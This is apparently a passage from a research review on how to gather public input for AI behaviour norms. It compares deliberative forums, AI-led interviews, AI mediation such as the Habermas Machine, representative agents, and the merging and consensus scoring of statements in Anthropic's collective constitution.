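| October 2024 | AI agents | Nearly 900 in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey | 1,033 |
| November 2025 | AI wearables | 319 in the United States | Yes, size not given |
| November 2025, industry-wide | AI agents | 503 in the United States and India | None mentioned |

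One of the clearest changes in 2023 was a fall in support for chatbots that use a person's past conversations without telling them. Before the forum, 43.7% of the American participants favoured the practice and 35.7% opposed it. Afterwards, 34.0% favoured it and 51.8% opposed it. On a scale from 0 to 10, their average rating fell by 0.6 points more than the control group's. Ratings also fell significantly more than the controls' in Brazil and Spain.

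But before the forum, 67.2% of the same Americans already favoured using past conversations if the chatbot informed users. The organisers had written both versions of the proposal, so an ordinary survey with the same wording would have shown that being informed mattered to people. How strongly they felt about this condition did change during the forum.

Chang and colleagues compared participants with controls on 36 proposals in four countries. They found significant differences in 30 of the 144 comparisons, while chance alone would produce about seven. Spain had 11 of the significant differences and the United States had four.

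Some of these differences are doubtful. The organisers assigned volunteers at random to the forum or the control group, but only 39% of the people invited to the forum took part, while 74% of the controls completed the second survey. In Germany, the two groups already differed significantly on 13 proposals before anyone had discussed anything.

Differences between participants and controls before discussion can look like effects of discussion. For example, American participants became more supportive of chatbots using past conversations if users know about it and can delete their history. Their average rating rose from 6.98 to 7.50, a significantly larger increase than the controls had. But the controls started at 7.49 and hardly changed, so both groups ended with about the same average rating.

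### What changes people's minds

*Beyond Polarization* reanalyses the 2023 forum by measuring how often two participants swapped places, meaning that the one who favoured a proposal more before the forum favoured it less than the other afterwards. On a typical question, about 34% of participant pairs swapped places, compared with 31% of control pairs. The difference appeared on 41 of 44 questions, so it is probably real, but most of the swapping also happens when people just answer the same survey twice.

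Participants also became more willing to take a position. Their share of "no opinion" answers fell from 9.2% to 5.9%, while the control group's stayed at about 8%. Participants' opinions converged slightly more than the control group's, although in an earlier forum on virtual worlds they converged slightly less. These results give little evidence that discussion eliminates disagreement. But they measure the spread of ratings on fixed proposals, and a group could keep that spread while its members stopped mentioning unusual ideas.

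Participants also learn from the forums, though unevenly. At the forum on wearables, the share who knew that "hallucination" means a model presenting false information as fact rose from 38.4% to 55.0%. The share who knew what kind of data language models use rose only from 12.0% to 13.4%. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab concludes that participants learned definitions but not necessarily how AI works.

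It is hard to say how much of the learning or opinion change comes from discussion, because participants also get briefing papers, videos and access to experts, while controls get none of these, nor any discussion. In 2023, the briefing papers contained all the information needed to answer the knowledge questions, so participants could have learned the answers by reading.

The best evidence that conversation affects people's views comes from transcripts of an earlier poll, in which 617 people from American colleges discussed political and economic reforms in 116 groups. According to *Beyond Polarization*, groups whose members spoke more favourably of a proposal moved further towards it, especially when speakers backed up their points with examples or anecdotes. Even people who said nothing about a proposal tended to move with their group. The novelty of the arguments made no detectable difference.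 These are correlations, and the briefing papers may have influenced both what people said and what they came to think.

An exercise on political party funding suggests that facts can change people's views more than discussion does. Nesta's *What actually changes people's minds in a deliberation?* describes how 72 people in the United Kingdom divided points among six reforms. More public funding received 13% of the points at first, 14% after expert videos and small-group discussion, and 22% after participants learned how Ireland, South Australia and the United States fund their parties. Nesta, a British research and innovation foundation, singled out this option because its share changed most, and the earlier discussion may have prepared people for the examples. Still, an organiser who wants people to take an option seriously may do better to show them where it already exists than to give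 them more time for discussion.

### Meeting in person or online

Nesta's *We tested deliberation's biggest assumption. It didn't hold up* describes a randomised trial of whether people discuss things better in the same room, as many organisers believe. Between July and November 2025, Nesta held 36 workshops on AI in public services, 18 online and 18 in person in Newcastle, Birmingham and London. It randomly assigned 280 people to them. Both formats used the same three-and-a-half-hour plan, materials, core team of facilitators and digital platform.

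Participants rated the quality of the discussion at 4.76 out of 5 on average, based on whether everyone could contribute, whether people could explain different views and whether others listened. Five attitudes, including trust in public-sector AI and comfort with it, rose by an average of 0.39 points on a five-point scale. Neither result differed significantly between in-person and online workshops, but people enjoyed meeting in person more, rating it 9.26 out of 10 compared with 8.75 for online.

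The quality scores were so high that they left little room for a difference between face-to-face and online discussion. When nearly everyone chooses the top answer, a scale can't distinguish a good discussion from an excellent one. Even if every face-to-face participant had given full marks, the online average would still have been about 4.52.

Nesta argues that because the trial could detect a half-point difference in enjoyment, any differences it missed on other measures were probably smaller than that. This is less reassuring for attitudes. If the trial measured them as precisely as enjoyment, relative to the length of the scale, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.2 points or more. One format could therefore have changed attitudes 50% more than the other without Nesta noticing.

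The two formats also differed less than a town-hall meeting and an ordinary video call would. In its account of the method, Nesta explains that people who met in person sat round a table but watched videos and recorded their answers on tablets. Nesta was testing its own platform, which it offers to organisations that commission such workshops, and it warns that the results may not hold for Zoom or Teams.

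Every group in the trial had a discussion. Everyone also watched nine short animated videos about AI, and watching them alone at home might have changed people's attitudes just as much. Nesta included a live session with an AI expert in only half of the workshops. Nesta's *We dropped the expert Q&A from half our workshops. It barely mattered* reports no significant difference in any of the same outcomes. The videos had probably already answered many of the questions people wanted to ask. Nesta acknowledges that it did not measure whether participants reasoned better or were better informed.

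The trial did not count statements either, so it cannot show which format brings out more views. The study of recently pregnant American women did count themes and found almost no difference between formats, so online discussion is a sensible default for most collections. Nesta still sees good reasons to meet in person when the subject is sensitive, participants need particular support or the organiser has to build trust.

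### Reasons and exceptions

Ratings show how many people support a proposal but not when they would make an exception. By the end of the forum on wearables, only 16.0% of participants supported AI glasses that are always on and decide for themselves what to capture. But in the transcripts, some participants wanted the glasses to start recording in an emergency, and others wanted them to help disabled wearers interpret their surroundings without asking permission each time. Someone who rated the proposal 2 out of 10 might have agreed with either exception.

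A survey with only rating questions would have missed these exceptions, but one with an open question might have found them. The organisers could have asked the control group when, if ever, glasses should record without the wearer's instruction. Without that comparison, nobody knows whether people needed a conversation to think of the exceptions.

The industry-wide forum also produced conditional views. Participants were cautious about letting agents handle medical or financial tasks, but more open to it if the user had to give final approval. They wanted agents to adapt to a user's culture by asking about it rather than guessing from location or language, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026). These views give developers useful instructions, but neither Meta's summary nor Stanford's includes the ratings from before the discussion, and the organisers may have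 written the conditions into the proposals, as they did in 2023.

Google DeepMind's *STELA* project came closer to collecting norm statements. Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) held eight 90-minute online focus groups with 44 Americans from four historically marginalised groups: women, Latino people, African Americans and Southeast Asians. Each session included four to six people from one of these groups.

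Participants read six to nine invented conversations with a chatbot, privately rated how appropriate its answers were, and wrote their reasons. They then discussed each conversation with a moderator and rated it again without seeing one another's ratings. In one conversation, the chatbot told a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia that he no longer counted as underprivileged and so could not get a scholarship. A participant thought the chatbot should have said that it couldn't tell and referred him to someone who could.

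Two researchers turned participants' comments into 38 rules. When someone complained that an answer "came off as judgmental and mean", the researchers wrote that a chatbot should not be rude or judgemental towards the user. Other rules forbid it to assume anything about a user's identity or intentions, or to infer race from skin colour. Experts on each community then checked the rules against what participants had said.

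Bergman and colleagues compared the result with rules that developers had written for three models, Claude, Sparrow and Llama 2:

| Share of rules about | STELA | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 10.6% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Impartiality | 21.3% | 0% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Helpfulness | 19.1% | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
| Human rights | 0% | 11.0% | 0% | 13.3% |

This suggests that participants had concerns that developers had largely overlooked, but not that discussion was needed to find them. The STELA rules differ from the developers' rules in who supplied the views, what those people were looking at and who wrote the final wording. The researchers had also chosen conversations about demeaning or biased speech, which invited comments about fairness but gave participants worried about privacy little reason to mention it.

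Bergman and colleagues expected discussion to expose people to perspectives they would not typically encounter in a survey. They could have tested this with the material they already had by drawing up one set of rules from the written reasons and another from the transcripts. Any rule found only in the second set would have been added by the discussion. They drew their rules from the discussions alone, so their study leaves this benefit plausible but untested.

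In the first session with each community, the moderator asked what was missing from the examples, and the researchers used the replies to choose conversations for the second session. This step is worth copying because it gives participants some control over the subjects they discuss, unlike the Community Forums' fixed lists of proposals.

Discussion does not necessarily make people's statements more specific. *Making good* (O’Keeffe, 2025) describes discussions about AI and the public good with 47 people in Belfast, Brixton and Southampton. The project, which was meant to complement a national survey, brought out local differences and a wish for more community control over AI. But its four final expectations are broad, and one is simply that AI should be responsibly deployed. The 40 people who took part in ai@cam's *AI Public Dialogues* in Liverpool and Cambridge made similarly broad calls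 for transparency and independent regulators. Participants in both projects discussed AI in society, whereas STELA's participants judged particular answers. The choice of material probably affects how specific the statements are at least as much as discussion does.

O'Keeffe let participants help develop the four expectations in a final workshop. A workshop like this gives people a chance to correct a researcher who has misunderstood them, which a one-time form does not.

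### When to hold the discussion, and what it costs

In most collections, people should write privately before they read each other's statements or discuss them. The group can then spend its time on vague or conflicting statements. Afterwards, everyone should revise their own statements in private. STELA followed much the same order with its ratings.

Collecting some views before people read the briefing may also capture worries that they would later leave out. In all ten national samples from the Community Forums between 2023 and 2025, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives was 1 to 12 percentage points higher after the event than before it. They may have been right to change their minds, but someone who has just become more comfortable with AI may not bother to write down an earlier worry.

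Discussion should come before writing when people don't yet know enough to say anything useful. At the start of the wearables forum, fewer than half of the participants could identify an accurate description of an AI wearable. A short video can often give people enough background without exposing them to one another's opinions, as Nesta's result with the expert sessions suggests. Starting with conversation makes more sense when people find writing difficult, or when the organiser doesn't know enough about a community to ask a sensible question. Even then, it helps to let each person give a first answer privately, aloud if necessary.

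Each discussion participant costs their payment plus a share of the cost of running the session. STELA paid $150 for two hours, including the written task. Assuming the moderator, recording and transcription cost $600 per session, that would add about $109 per person in an average group of five or six, for a total of roughly $260. Twenty minutes of solitary writing at the same hourly rate costs $25, so one person in a discussion would cost about as much as ten people writing alone.

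The difference in staff time is smaller but still large. In the hospital study by Woudstra and colleagues, focus groups took about 5.3 hours of the researchers' time per participant, and the online survey took about 1.9. Nesta reports that its online workshops cost less than those in person but publishes no figures. Holding groups online does not always save money, since video groups in the pregnancy study were cheaper only when the researchers counted travel.

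Recruitment is harder too. The polling firm YouGov interviewed more than 16,000 people to find the 1,545 who took part in the 2023 forum. People willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may differ from those who aren't, and weighting by age and education cannot fully correct for that.

Only some participants need to join the discussion. On the figures above, $10,000 would pay for 200 people to write alone and for about 19 of them to meet afterwards in three or four groups. The writers would supply most of the variety, and the groups could work out what unclear statements mean and where they need exceptions.

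## Using AI to interview, mediate or speak for participants

Individual interviews take researchers a lot of time, as the hospital study by Woudstra and colleagues showed. An AI system can now ask the questions and record the answers, so an organiser could interview thousands of people instead of dozens. AI systems can also draft a statement for a group, or take a person's place in a discussion. All three uses let people contribute without waiting for a turn, but a language model then chooses some of the questions or words.

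### Interviewing people one at a time

An AI interviewer asks each person open questions, usually from a list the organisers have written, and writes follow-up questions based on the answers. Nobody else is there to talk over the person or judge what she says. The follow-ups may also help her go beyond her first thoughts.

The main danger is that the AI interviewer asks leading questions. Suppose someone says that a chatbot should not give medical advice, and the interviewer asks, "So you'd want it to send people to a doctor instead?" Most people will say yes, and the collection will then include a norm statement that came from the model. A hundred human interviewers who made this mistake would probably lead people in different directions, whereas one model may lead thousands of people in the same direction.

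Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* is the largest AI-led interview study about AI. A version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages during one week in December 2025. Anthropic had already tested the interviewer on 1,250 professionals. Everyone answered the same main questions about what they wanted and didn't want from AI, then follow-up questions based on their answers. The most common worries were unreliable answers (27%), jobs and the economy (22%) and loss of human autonomy (22%).

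The follow-up questions changed what people talked about. Many began with productivity, but when the interviewer asked what this would make possible for them, they talked about other things, such as time with their families. They may have wanted those things all along, or the question may have prompted the answer, because it assumes that people want productivity for the sake of something else. A person who simply likes being good at her job might feel obliged to come up with a deeper reason. To find out which explanation was right, Anthropic would have had to leave out the follow-ups for a random part of the sample.

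Claude also sorted the answers. It put each person's main hope into a single category, so anyone who wanted two things equally was counted under only one. All the participants used Claude, so people who avoid AI were left out. Most of the published answers are hopes and fears, so a developer would still have to work out what rule for a chatbot, if any, follows from them.

In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI interviewer gets as much out of people as a human one. They randomly assigned 41 university students to one or the other. All the interviews were by text chat and used the same guide, which asked about times when students had needed help with their studies. The two human interviewers had some training but were not experts.

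| | AI interviewer | Human interviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Median length of interview | 28.9 minutes | 28.3 minutes |
| Questions answered | 31 | 14 |
| Time to produce the next question | 3 seconds | 39 seconds |
| Characters per answer | 112 | 150 |
| Characters per interview | 3,244 | 1,968 |
| How specific the answers were, from 1 to 5 | 3.6 | 3.8 |

With a human interviewer, students spent about 9 of the 28 minutes waiting for the next question (14 × 39 seconds). The AI interviewer removed most of this wait, and students wrote 65% more in total. The advantage would probably shrink in a spoken interview, where a human doesn't have to type. Answers did not differ significantly in length or specificity, but the sample was so small that human interviewers could be ahead by as much as 0.7 points on specificity.

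Five of the 20 students interviewed by the AI skipped questions a total of 22 times, while no one skipped a question from a human interviewer. The five may have felt freer to refuse a machine, which would be an advantage on sensitive subjects, or they may have been tired of its questions. Guven and colleagues measured how much students wrote but not how many different things they said.

*InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI interviewers on 450 people. In the interviews that participants rated worst, the most common problem was that the interviewer kept asking the same thing. One participant complained, "This is the sixth time you've asked me the same question". All five systems used the same language model, so the differences between them came from their design, which organisers can change.

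People who felt uncomfortable often pressed a button to report the question, or left a note in the survey afterwards, instead of telling the interviewer. An organiser who offers neither a button nor a survey may never learn that a question upset people.

Ivey and colleagues also propose two counts that would suit a collection of norm statements. One is the number of times the interviewer suggests an answer or builds an assumption into a question. The other is the number of relevant answers on subjects outside the interview guide, which indicates whether participants are raising anything the organisers hadn't already thought of.

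Writing an AI interviewer's main questions in advance can give the model less chance to express opinions of its own. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) took this approach in 45-minute interviews about people's lives and their views on employment policy, and still completed more than 90 interviews in two days.

Letting the model discuss the issue with participants is riskier. In *DeliberationBench (2026)*, participants talked with a language model for about ten minutes on average, and about 44% said afterwards that the conversation had changed their views on generative AI policy. That may be welcome if the model informs people well, but here too the organiser should collect a first set of statements before the conversation.

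### Drafting a statement for a group

A human mediator may speak to each side privately and then propose wording that everybody could accept. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind presented an AI system that does this in writing. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The procedure took about 15 minutes per question, usually with five people:

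1. Each person privately writes an opinion, which averaged 65 words.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks the winner. The system repeats this to produce several winners.
4. The members themselves rank these winners, and the top one becomes the group's first statement.
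5. Each person privately criticises this statement. The system drafts revised versions in the same way, and the members rank them.
6. The members choose between the first statement and the best revised one.

Everyone writes at the same time, so nobody has to wait. Members cannot dominate by talking, and they do not have to criticise the statement in front of each other.

Tessler and colleagues compared the system with human mediators by forming 75 groups of six and asking one member of each to mediate, with some training and a bonus for winning statements. The other members preferred the system's statement 56% of the time. Outside judges found its statements clearer and better at capturing the majority's view, but no better at including the minority's. The human mediators were not professionals, and the language model is now several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

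Groups also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentage of members in favour and the percentage against. The gap grew by about 8 points on average, which is equivalent to one person in a group of five switching from the minority to the majority on one of every five questions. Groups that only read and rated one another's opinions did not move closer, so people were apparently responding to the group statements, not just to one another's views. The results were similar in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people who matched the UK population.

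The statements represented minority opinions fairly well. Minorities made up 29% of group members on average, and their opinions had an estimated weight, based on text embeddings, of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in those written after the criticisms. However, people's own opinions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The original majority grew in 29–32% of cases and the minority in 20–26%.

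These weights place every opinion on a line between agreeing and disagreeing, which is too crude for many norms. In the bullying example, Ben wanted a chatbot to tell a child's parents unless the parents were the ones hurting the child. A group statement could fall halfway between supporters and opponents of telling parents and still omit this exception. The criticism stage would at least give Ben a second chance to have it included.

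Later work supports some parts of the method and disputes others. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report that the predicted vote contributed more to the statements' popularity than any other part of the system. They point out that organisers could replace the voting rule with one that gives minorities more weight.

In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) argue for changing the original rule because it can overrule a minority to satisfy a slight majority. Even if minorities have good weight on average, no particular minority is guaranteed any. Under the proposed rule, a share *t* of the group can block a statement if all of its members prefer more than a share 1 − *t* of the alternatives to it.

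The Habermas Machine considered 16 drafts for each statement it showed the group. If a group of five used the new rule to choose among 16 drafts, two allies could block any draft if they both preferred the same 10 or more others to it. Ben alone could block only his three least favourite drafts. This would spare him the worst results but would not put his exception into the text. Chooi and colleagues tested the idea on preferences generated by ChatGPT and found that common voting rules sometimes chose statements that did badly by this standard. They have not yet shown how often this happens in real groups.

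Other critics object to the goal of maximising consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs (2026)* summarises Volpe's argument that a system built for this goal may conflict with deliberation itself, and that Habermas never said deliberation should aim at consensus. Tessler and colleagues had replied to a similar worry in 2024 that a group statement can describe disagreement as well as agreement.

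A more practical problem is that statements acceptable to everyone tend to be vague. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of turning the same opinions into one statement, using two language models as judges. The method that represented people best scored only 2.2 out of 5 from one judge and 1.5 from the other on whether a policymaker could act on the statement. Statements from a model simply told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. One judge rated these specific statements much worse than the best method's at representing people, but the other rated them nearly as good. The comparison covered ten discussions and had no human judges, so it is unclear how much representation a group gives up for a usable statement.

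A developer who wants varied norms therefore gets more from the private opinions at the start of the procedure than from the group statement at the end, so the organiser should keep all of those opinions. Participants write them before anyone else has influenced their views, as in the silent stage of the Nominal Group Technique.

An AI system can also facilitate discussions between participants. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table (2025)*, an AI facilitator got the quietest members to contribute more and increased the range of information groups shared, without making discussions longer. The groups were no more likely to choose the best option, but that matters less when the aim is only to collect views.

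### Speaking for participants

Few people have time to join every discussion that affects them. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that each interview one person and then argue on that person's behalf in a discussion with other people's agents. As in NGT and Delphi, people give their views before hearing the group's. Each agent then sends one message per round, and a separate AI writer revises a draft policy.

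Anthis and colleagues first used simulated people, who held 1,000 discussions to draft rules for swarms, which are large numbers of AI agents working together. The task resembles writing norm statements, and it produced some unusual ideas, such as protecting agents that report misconduct by other agents. But every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the simulated people already agreed.

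Real people would rarely agree so fast. *The Deliberative Deficit (2026)* suggests one reason is that language models learn from overlapping text, so they start from more similar views than randomly selected people do. Agents that reach agreement may never have disagreed. Discussion can make them even more alike. According to *More Is Not More (2026)*, simulated people who talk to each other come to frame an issue in the same way, even when nobody has told them to seek consensus.

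To create real conflict, Anthis and colleagues gave the agents a budget to divide among four priorities. For AI and privacy, these were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and personal ownership of data. They measured a person's influence by how close the final budget came to the one she wanted:

similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the four differences)

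If someone wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 among four priorities, and each priority gets 25, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. These add up to 40, so the similarity is 80.

In 5,947 simulated discussions, people gained influence if they told their agent to write longer messages, to cooperate less or to state their preferences as numbers. Honest numbers helped more than exaggerated ones. Agents that spoke later also had more influence, perhaps because nobody could answer them before the writer revised the draft. Agents using Claude Opus 5 gained the most influence, and those using Mistral Large gained the least.

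So people can dominate through an agent as well as in person, and those who know how to instruct one have an advantage. An organiser can reduce this advantage by giving every agent the same model and word limit and by changing the speaking order each round. Stopping people from telling their agents to be stubborn is harder. When Anthis and colleagues asked human participants about this kind of manipulation, 80% were moderately or extremely worried.

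Those participants were 746 Americans who each tried three procedures in random order and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 10:

| Procedure | What the person did | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Discussed the budget with four AI agents | 7.6 |
| Agents | Gave an interview, after which an agent spoke for them | 6.9 |
| Single AI | Gave an interview to one model, which wrote the policy alone | 6.1 |

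None of these is a discussion among humans. In the direct version, one person faced four AI agents that played other people, and some participants found it hard to keep up. The rating of 7.6 therefore does not show how people would feel about an ordinary group. When asked to compare agents with a discussion among humans, participants split evenly.

Anthis and colleagues emphasise that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion, a figure that comes from a separate questionnaire. On the ratings in the table, agents closed only about half of the gap (0.8 of 1.5 points). People considered agents about as fair as direct discussion and generally thought their agent had represented them accurately, although one wrote that theirs had been "steamrolled".

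The budget task can't show whether agents preserve the variety of people's views, because the researchers chose all four priorities. A participant who worried that a company might train a chatbot on a dead relative's messages could not add this as a fifth priority. She could only move money towards consent or ownership, and her reason would not appear in the final figures.

### Signs that AI assistance narrows views

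Low and colleagues studied Habermolt, a public website where AI agents take part in discussions for their users. An agent can write its user's opinion from stored notes about them, or interview them on the topic first. Low and colleagues used text embeddings to score how similar the opinions in each discussion were, as a measure of variety.

| How the agent produced the opinion | Average similarity | Opinions |
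|---|---|---|
| From notes, on the platform | 0.745 | 766 |
| Through an agent that the user ran elsewhere | 0.747 | 107 |
| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote from notes began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes did not make the opinions more distinctive. Agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, wrote opinions that were just as similar, so the quirks of a single model probably don't fully explain the similarity. Low and colleagues suspect that the model's own view of the topic was replacing the user's.

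The figures suggest that an agent should ask its user about the topic instead of guessing, but the evidence is limited. Only 33 opinions came after an interview, and users chose when to give an interview. Shared openings may also have raised the similarity scores of opinions that differed in substance. Most importantly, the data included no opinions that people had written without help, so the figures do not show whether an AI interview preserves as much variety as writing alone.

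*MimiTalk (2025)* seems to point the other way. In 121 AI-led interviews, people used a slightly more varied vocabulary than in 1,271 human-led interviews from another collection. But the two sets were not part of the same experiment, and the comparison measured vocabulary rather than views.

Even after a good interview, a model can lose important details when it rewrites what a participant said. It might turn "It shouldn't act like my gran's friend, because she has dementia and thinks it's a real person" into "AI systems should be transparent with vulnerable users," which leaves out the dementia and the false friendship. Another participant's complaint about advertising to teenagers could become almost the same sentence, and an editor would then merge the two. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, warn that summaries by language models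 often under-represent minority views, which are also scarce in the models' training data.

Organisers can't rely on participants to correct such mistakes later. Of 91 Habermolt users whose agents had submitted an opinion, only 8 revised one, although the site sent weekly emails inviting them to check. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but many probably never looked. Organisers would do better to show people the new wording next to their own words at the end of the interview and ask which of their points is missing. People then have to look for omissions, whereas if they are asked to approve the wording, they will mostly just click "yes".

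An organiser can also measure directly how many ideas rewriting removes, by having some coders count the different ideas in a sample of original answers and other coders count those in the rewritten versions. If 200 answers contain 90 ideas and the rewritten versions contain 70, rewriting has removed about 20.

To test an AI interviewer, researchers could give a random half of the participants follow-up questions that the model adapts to their answers, and give the rest only neutral ones such as "Can you say more about that?" If the first half raise more ideas, coders should check the transcripts to see whether the participant or the model mentioned each idea first.

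## How to merge and select statements without losing minority views

A varied collection of statements can become a narrow list when organisers merge similar statements, score them and choose a cutoff. In 2023, Anthropic's participants submitted 1,127 statements. Moderation left 275, and the published list has 75 principles, though much of what disappeared was repetition.

Anthropic first scored the 275 statements and selected the highest-scoring ones until they covered 95 different ideas. It then merged near-duplicates and reworded the results as principles. In its later project, OpenAI merged criteria before choosing among them.

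### What merging removes

Three people merged the statements separately, then settled their differences by consensus, reducing about 70 statements to 34. Some merges lost nothing, as when they merged "The AI should be fair" into a statement that the AI must be fair and impartial.

Other merges changed the meaning. One participant wanted balanced information reflecting "both sides of the political spectrum", and another wanted all sides of "a question or political disagreement". The team merged these and a third, more general statement into a rule about information that reflects "all sides of a situation". The rule doesn't mention politics and seems to cover settled questions of fact as well. In another case, a participant wrote that the AI should show concern for everyone and stick to facts, but the merged version kept only the part about facts.

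When organizers merge two statements, nobody has voted on the new wording, and it may have less support than either original. If 90% of people agree with each statement and different people object to each, only 80% agree with both parts of the merged one.

Merging was also uneven. Anthropic wanted to avoid giving an idea extra weight just because several people had submitted it. But 13 statements about honesty and reliability became 8, while 3 about people with disabilities became 1. If every principle counts equally in training, honesty and reliability still get far more weight than disability.

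Organisers should publish the original statements beside the merged ones, as Anthropic did, so that others can find mistakes. In Anthropic's table, the entry for accepting different kinds of people lists two statements about asking users for clarification, apparently by accident, so readers can't check what participants said about acceptance.

Organisers who are unsure whether to merge two similar statements can keep them separate until after the vote. People who vote "agree" or "disagree" on each statement can support both versions, but in a Nominal Group Technique ranking, near-duplicates split the points. A merge is safe if it keeps every condition, example and mention of the people a rule is meant to help.

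### Group-aware consensus

Anthropic scored statements by group-aware consensus (GAC), the standard measure in Polis. For each opinion group, one estimates the probability that a randomly chosen member agrees with the statement, and then multiplies these probabilities:

GAC = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ

Here *k* is the number of opinion groups. If *A* members of a group agreed, out of *V* who voted on the statement, the estimate for that group is

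*p* = (*A* + 1) / (*V* + 2)

The added numbers prevent a few early votes from counting too much. If three people have voted and all agreed, the estimate is 0.8 rather than 1. The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, says in *Group Informed Consensus* that the score is meant to counter the tyranny of the majority. A statement that everyone in a large group supports and everyone in a small group rejects will score close to zero.

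Anthropic's cut-off worked out at 0.723. Ignoring the small correction for early votes, some possible results are:

| Agreement in each group | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 86% and 86% | 0.740 | Passes |
| 85% and 85% | 0.7225 | Just fails |
| 100% and 70% | 0.70 | Fails |
| 85%, 85% and 85% | 0.61 | Fails |

The last row shows a weakness of the score, which can fall when the software finds more groups even if support stays the same. A statement with 85% support in every group scores 0.72 if there are two groups but 0.61 if there are three. To reach 0.723 with equal support in every group, a statement needs about 85% agreement if there are two groups, 90% if there are three and 94% if there are five.

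The score protects a group's objections, however small the group, but only if the software has identified that group from the votes. Even if everyone in one group agrees, a statement fails when more than about 28% of the other group disagree or pass. But suppose blind participants make up 5% of each opinion group and all object to a rule that favours answers with pictures. If everyone else agrees, the rule scores 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and passes easily.

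A rule that matters greatly to one group can fail because the score doesn't measure how much people care. Anthropic acknowledges that it gave no extra weight to principles that people considered more important. For example, a rule that 70% of one group mildly supports and everyone in the other group considers vital will rank below a rule about politeness that 90% of both groups find acceptable.

The final list also omits disagreements. One statement put the common good before individual preferences, and another put individual liberty before collective welfare. Both were excluded because the groups did not agree on them, so a developer reading the list cannot see that people were divided on this question. Anthropic had labelled eight of its 21 seed statements as potentially controversial, and only one of those eight, about conspiracy theories, has a close counterpart among the 75 principles.

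Participants agreed on most statements, but the published list makes them look more united than they were. The median score was 0.70, and for a typical statement the share of "agree" votes exceeded that of "disagree" votes by about 75 percentage points.

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) found no significant link between a statement's ambiguity and its support across groups in four Polis datasets. It measured support as the lower of the two groups' agreement rates, which gives similar results to multiplying them. It therefore found no clear evidence that consensus scores favour ambiguous statements, which each side can read in its own way. A clear statement can still be too general to be useful, so the concern about bland lists remains.

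### How the software found two groups

Anthropic did not ask participants which side they were on. It used Polis's usual method, which infers opinion groups from the votes:

1. The software makes a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement.
2. It fills each missing vote with the average vote on that statement.
3. Principal component analysis finds the two directions in which participants' votes differ most, and places each participant on a flat map.
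4. A method called *k*-means divides the map into clusters, so that people are close to the centre of their own cluster.
5. The software tries between two and five clusters and keeps the number that separates people most clearly.

For Anthropic's participants, the answer was two groups.

Each step involves a choice that could change the groups and therefore the scores. Anthropic's 38,252 votes could fill at most about 14% of a table with 1,002 participants and 275 statements, so most entries had to be filled with averages. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) adds that principal component analysis was not designed for yes-or-no data, and that some people may be placed in a cluster whose centre is far from their views. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* acknowledges that there is no single right way to find the groups.

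The results can also be hard to reproduce. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) examined 119 Polis conversations and found that the exported groups cannot be reconstructed from the votes alone, partly because the software starts each new grouping from the previous one. The paper recommends that organisers clean and reanalyse their own data after voting ends. Anthropic published its data and calculations, so others can try a different grouping.

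Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, show how much the grouping can matter. They applied GAC to approval votes that 2,836 people cast on the 12 candidates in the 2007 French presidential election. François Bayrou, a centrist, won approval from 47% of these voters, with supporters across the political range. But GAC ranked him 11th because of where the software drew the line between groups.

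Blair and colleagues then hid some of the votes. GAC's ranking became noticeably less reliable when fewer than half remained, and in a simulation of how Polis chooses which statements to show, it was sometimes worse than having no ranking. The median Polis dataset in the collection they used contains only 15.5% of the possible votes. The experiment's percentages are not quite comparable with those for Anthropic's data, however. With 12 candidates, 15% leaves about two votes per person, whereas Anthropic's participants cast about 38 each, so its groups were probably more stable than those in the experiment.

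Blair and colleagues propose dividing people in many ways instead of one. To score a statement about privacy, for example, the software would first split people by their vote on free speech and check whether both sides support the privacy statement. It would then do the same with the votes on every other statement and average the results. Two such scores remained much more stable when votes were missing.

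A simpler alternative is to score each statement by its lowest agreement rate in any group, which *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) calls max-min agreement. A statement with 85% support in every group scores 0.85, whether there are two groups or three. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) points out that this score ignores group size and depends entirely on the group that agrees least. The score also shares GAC's main limitation of measuring agreement rather than importance.

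### Why Anthropic stopped at 95 ideas

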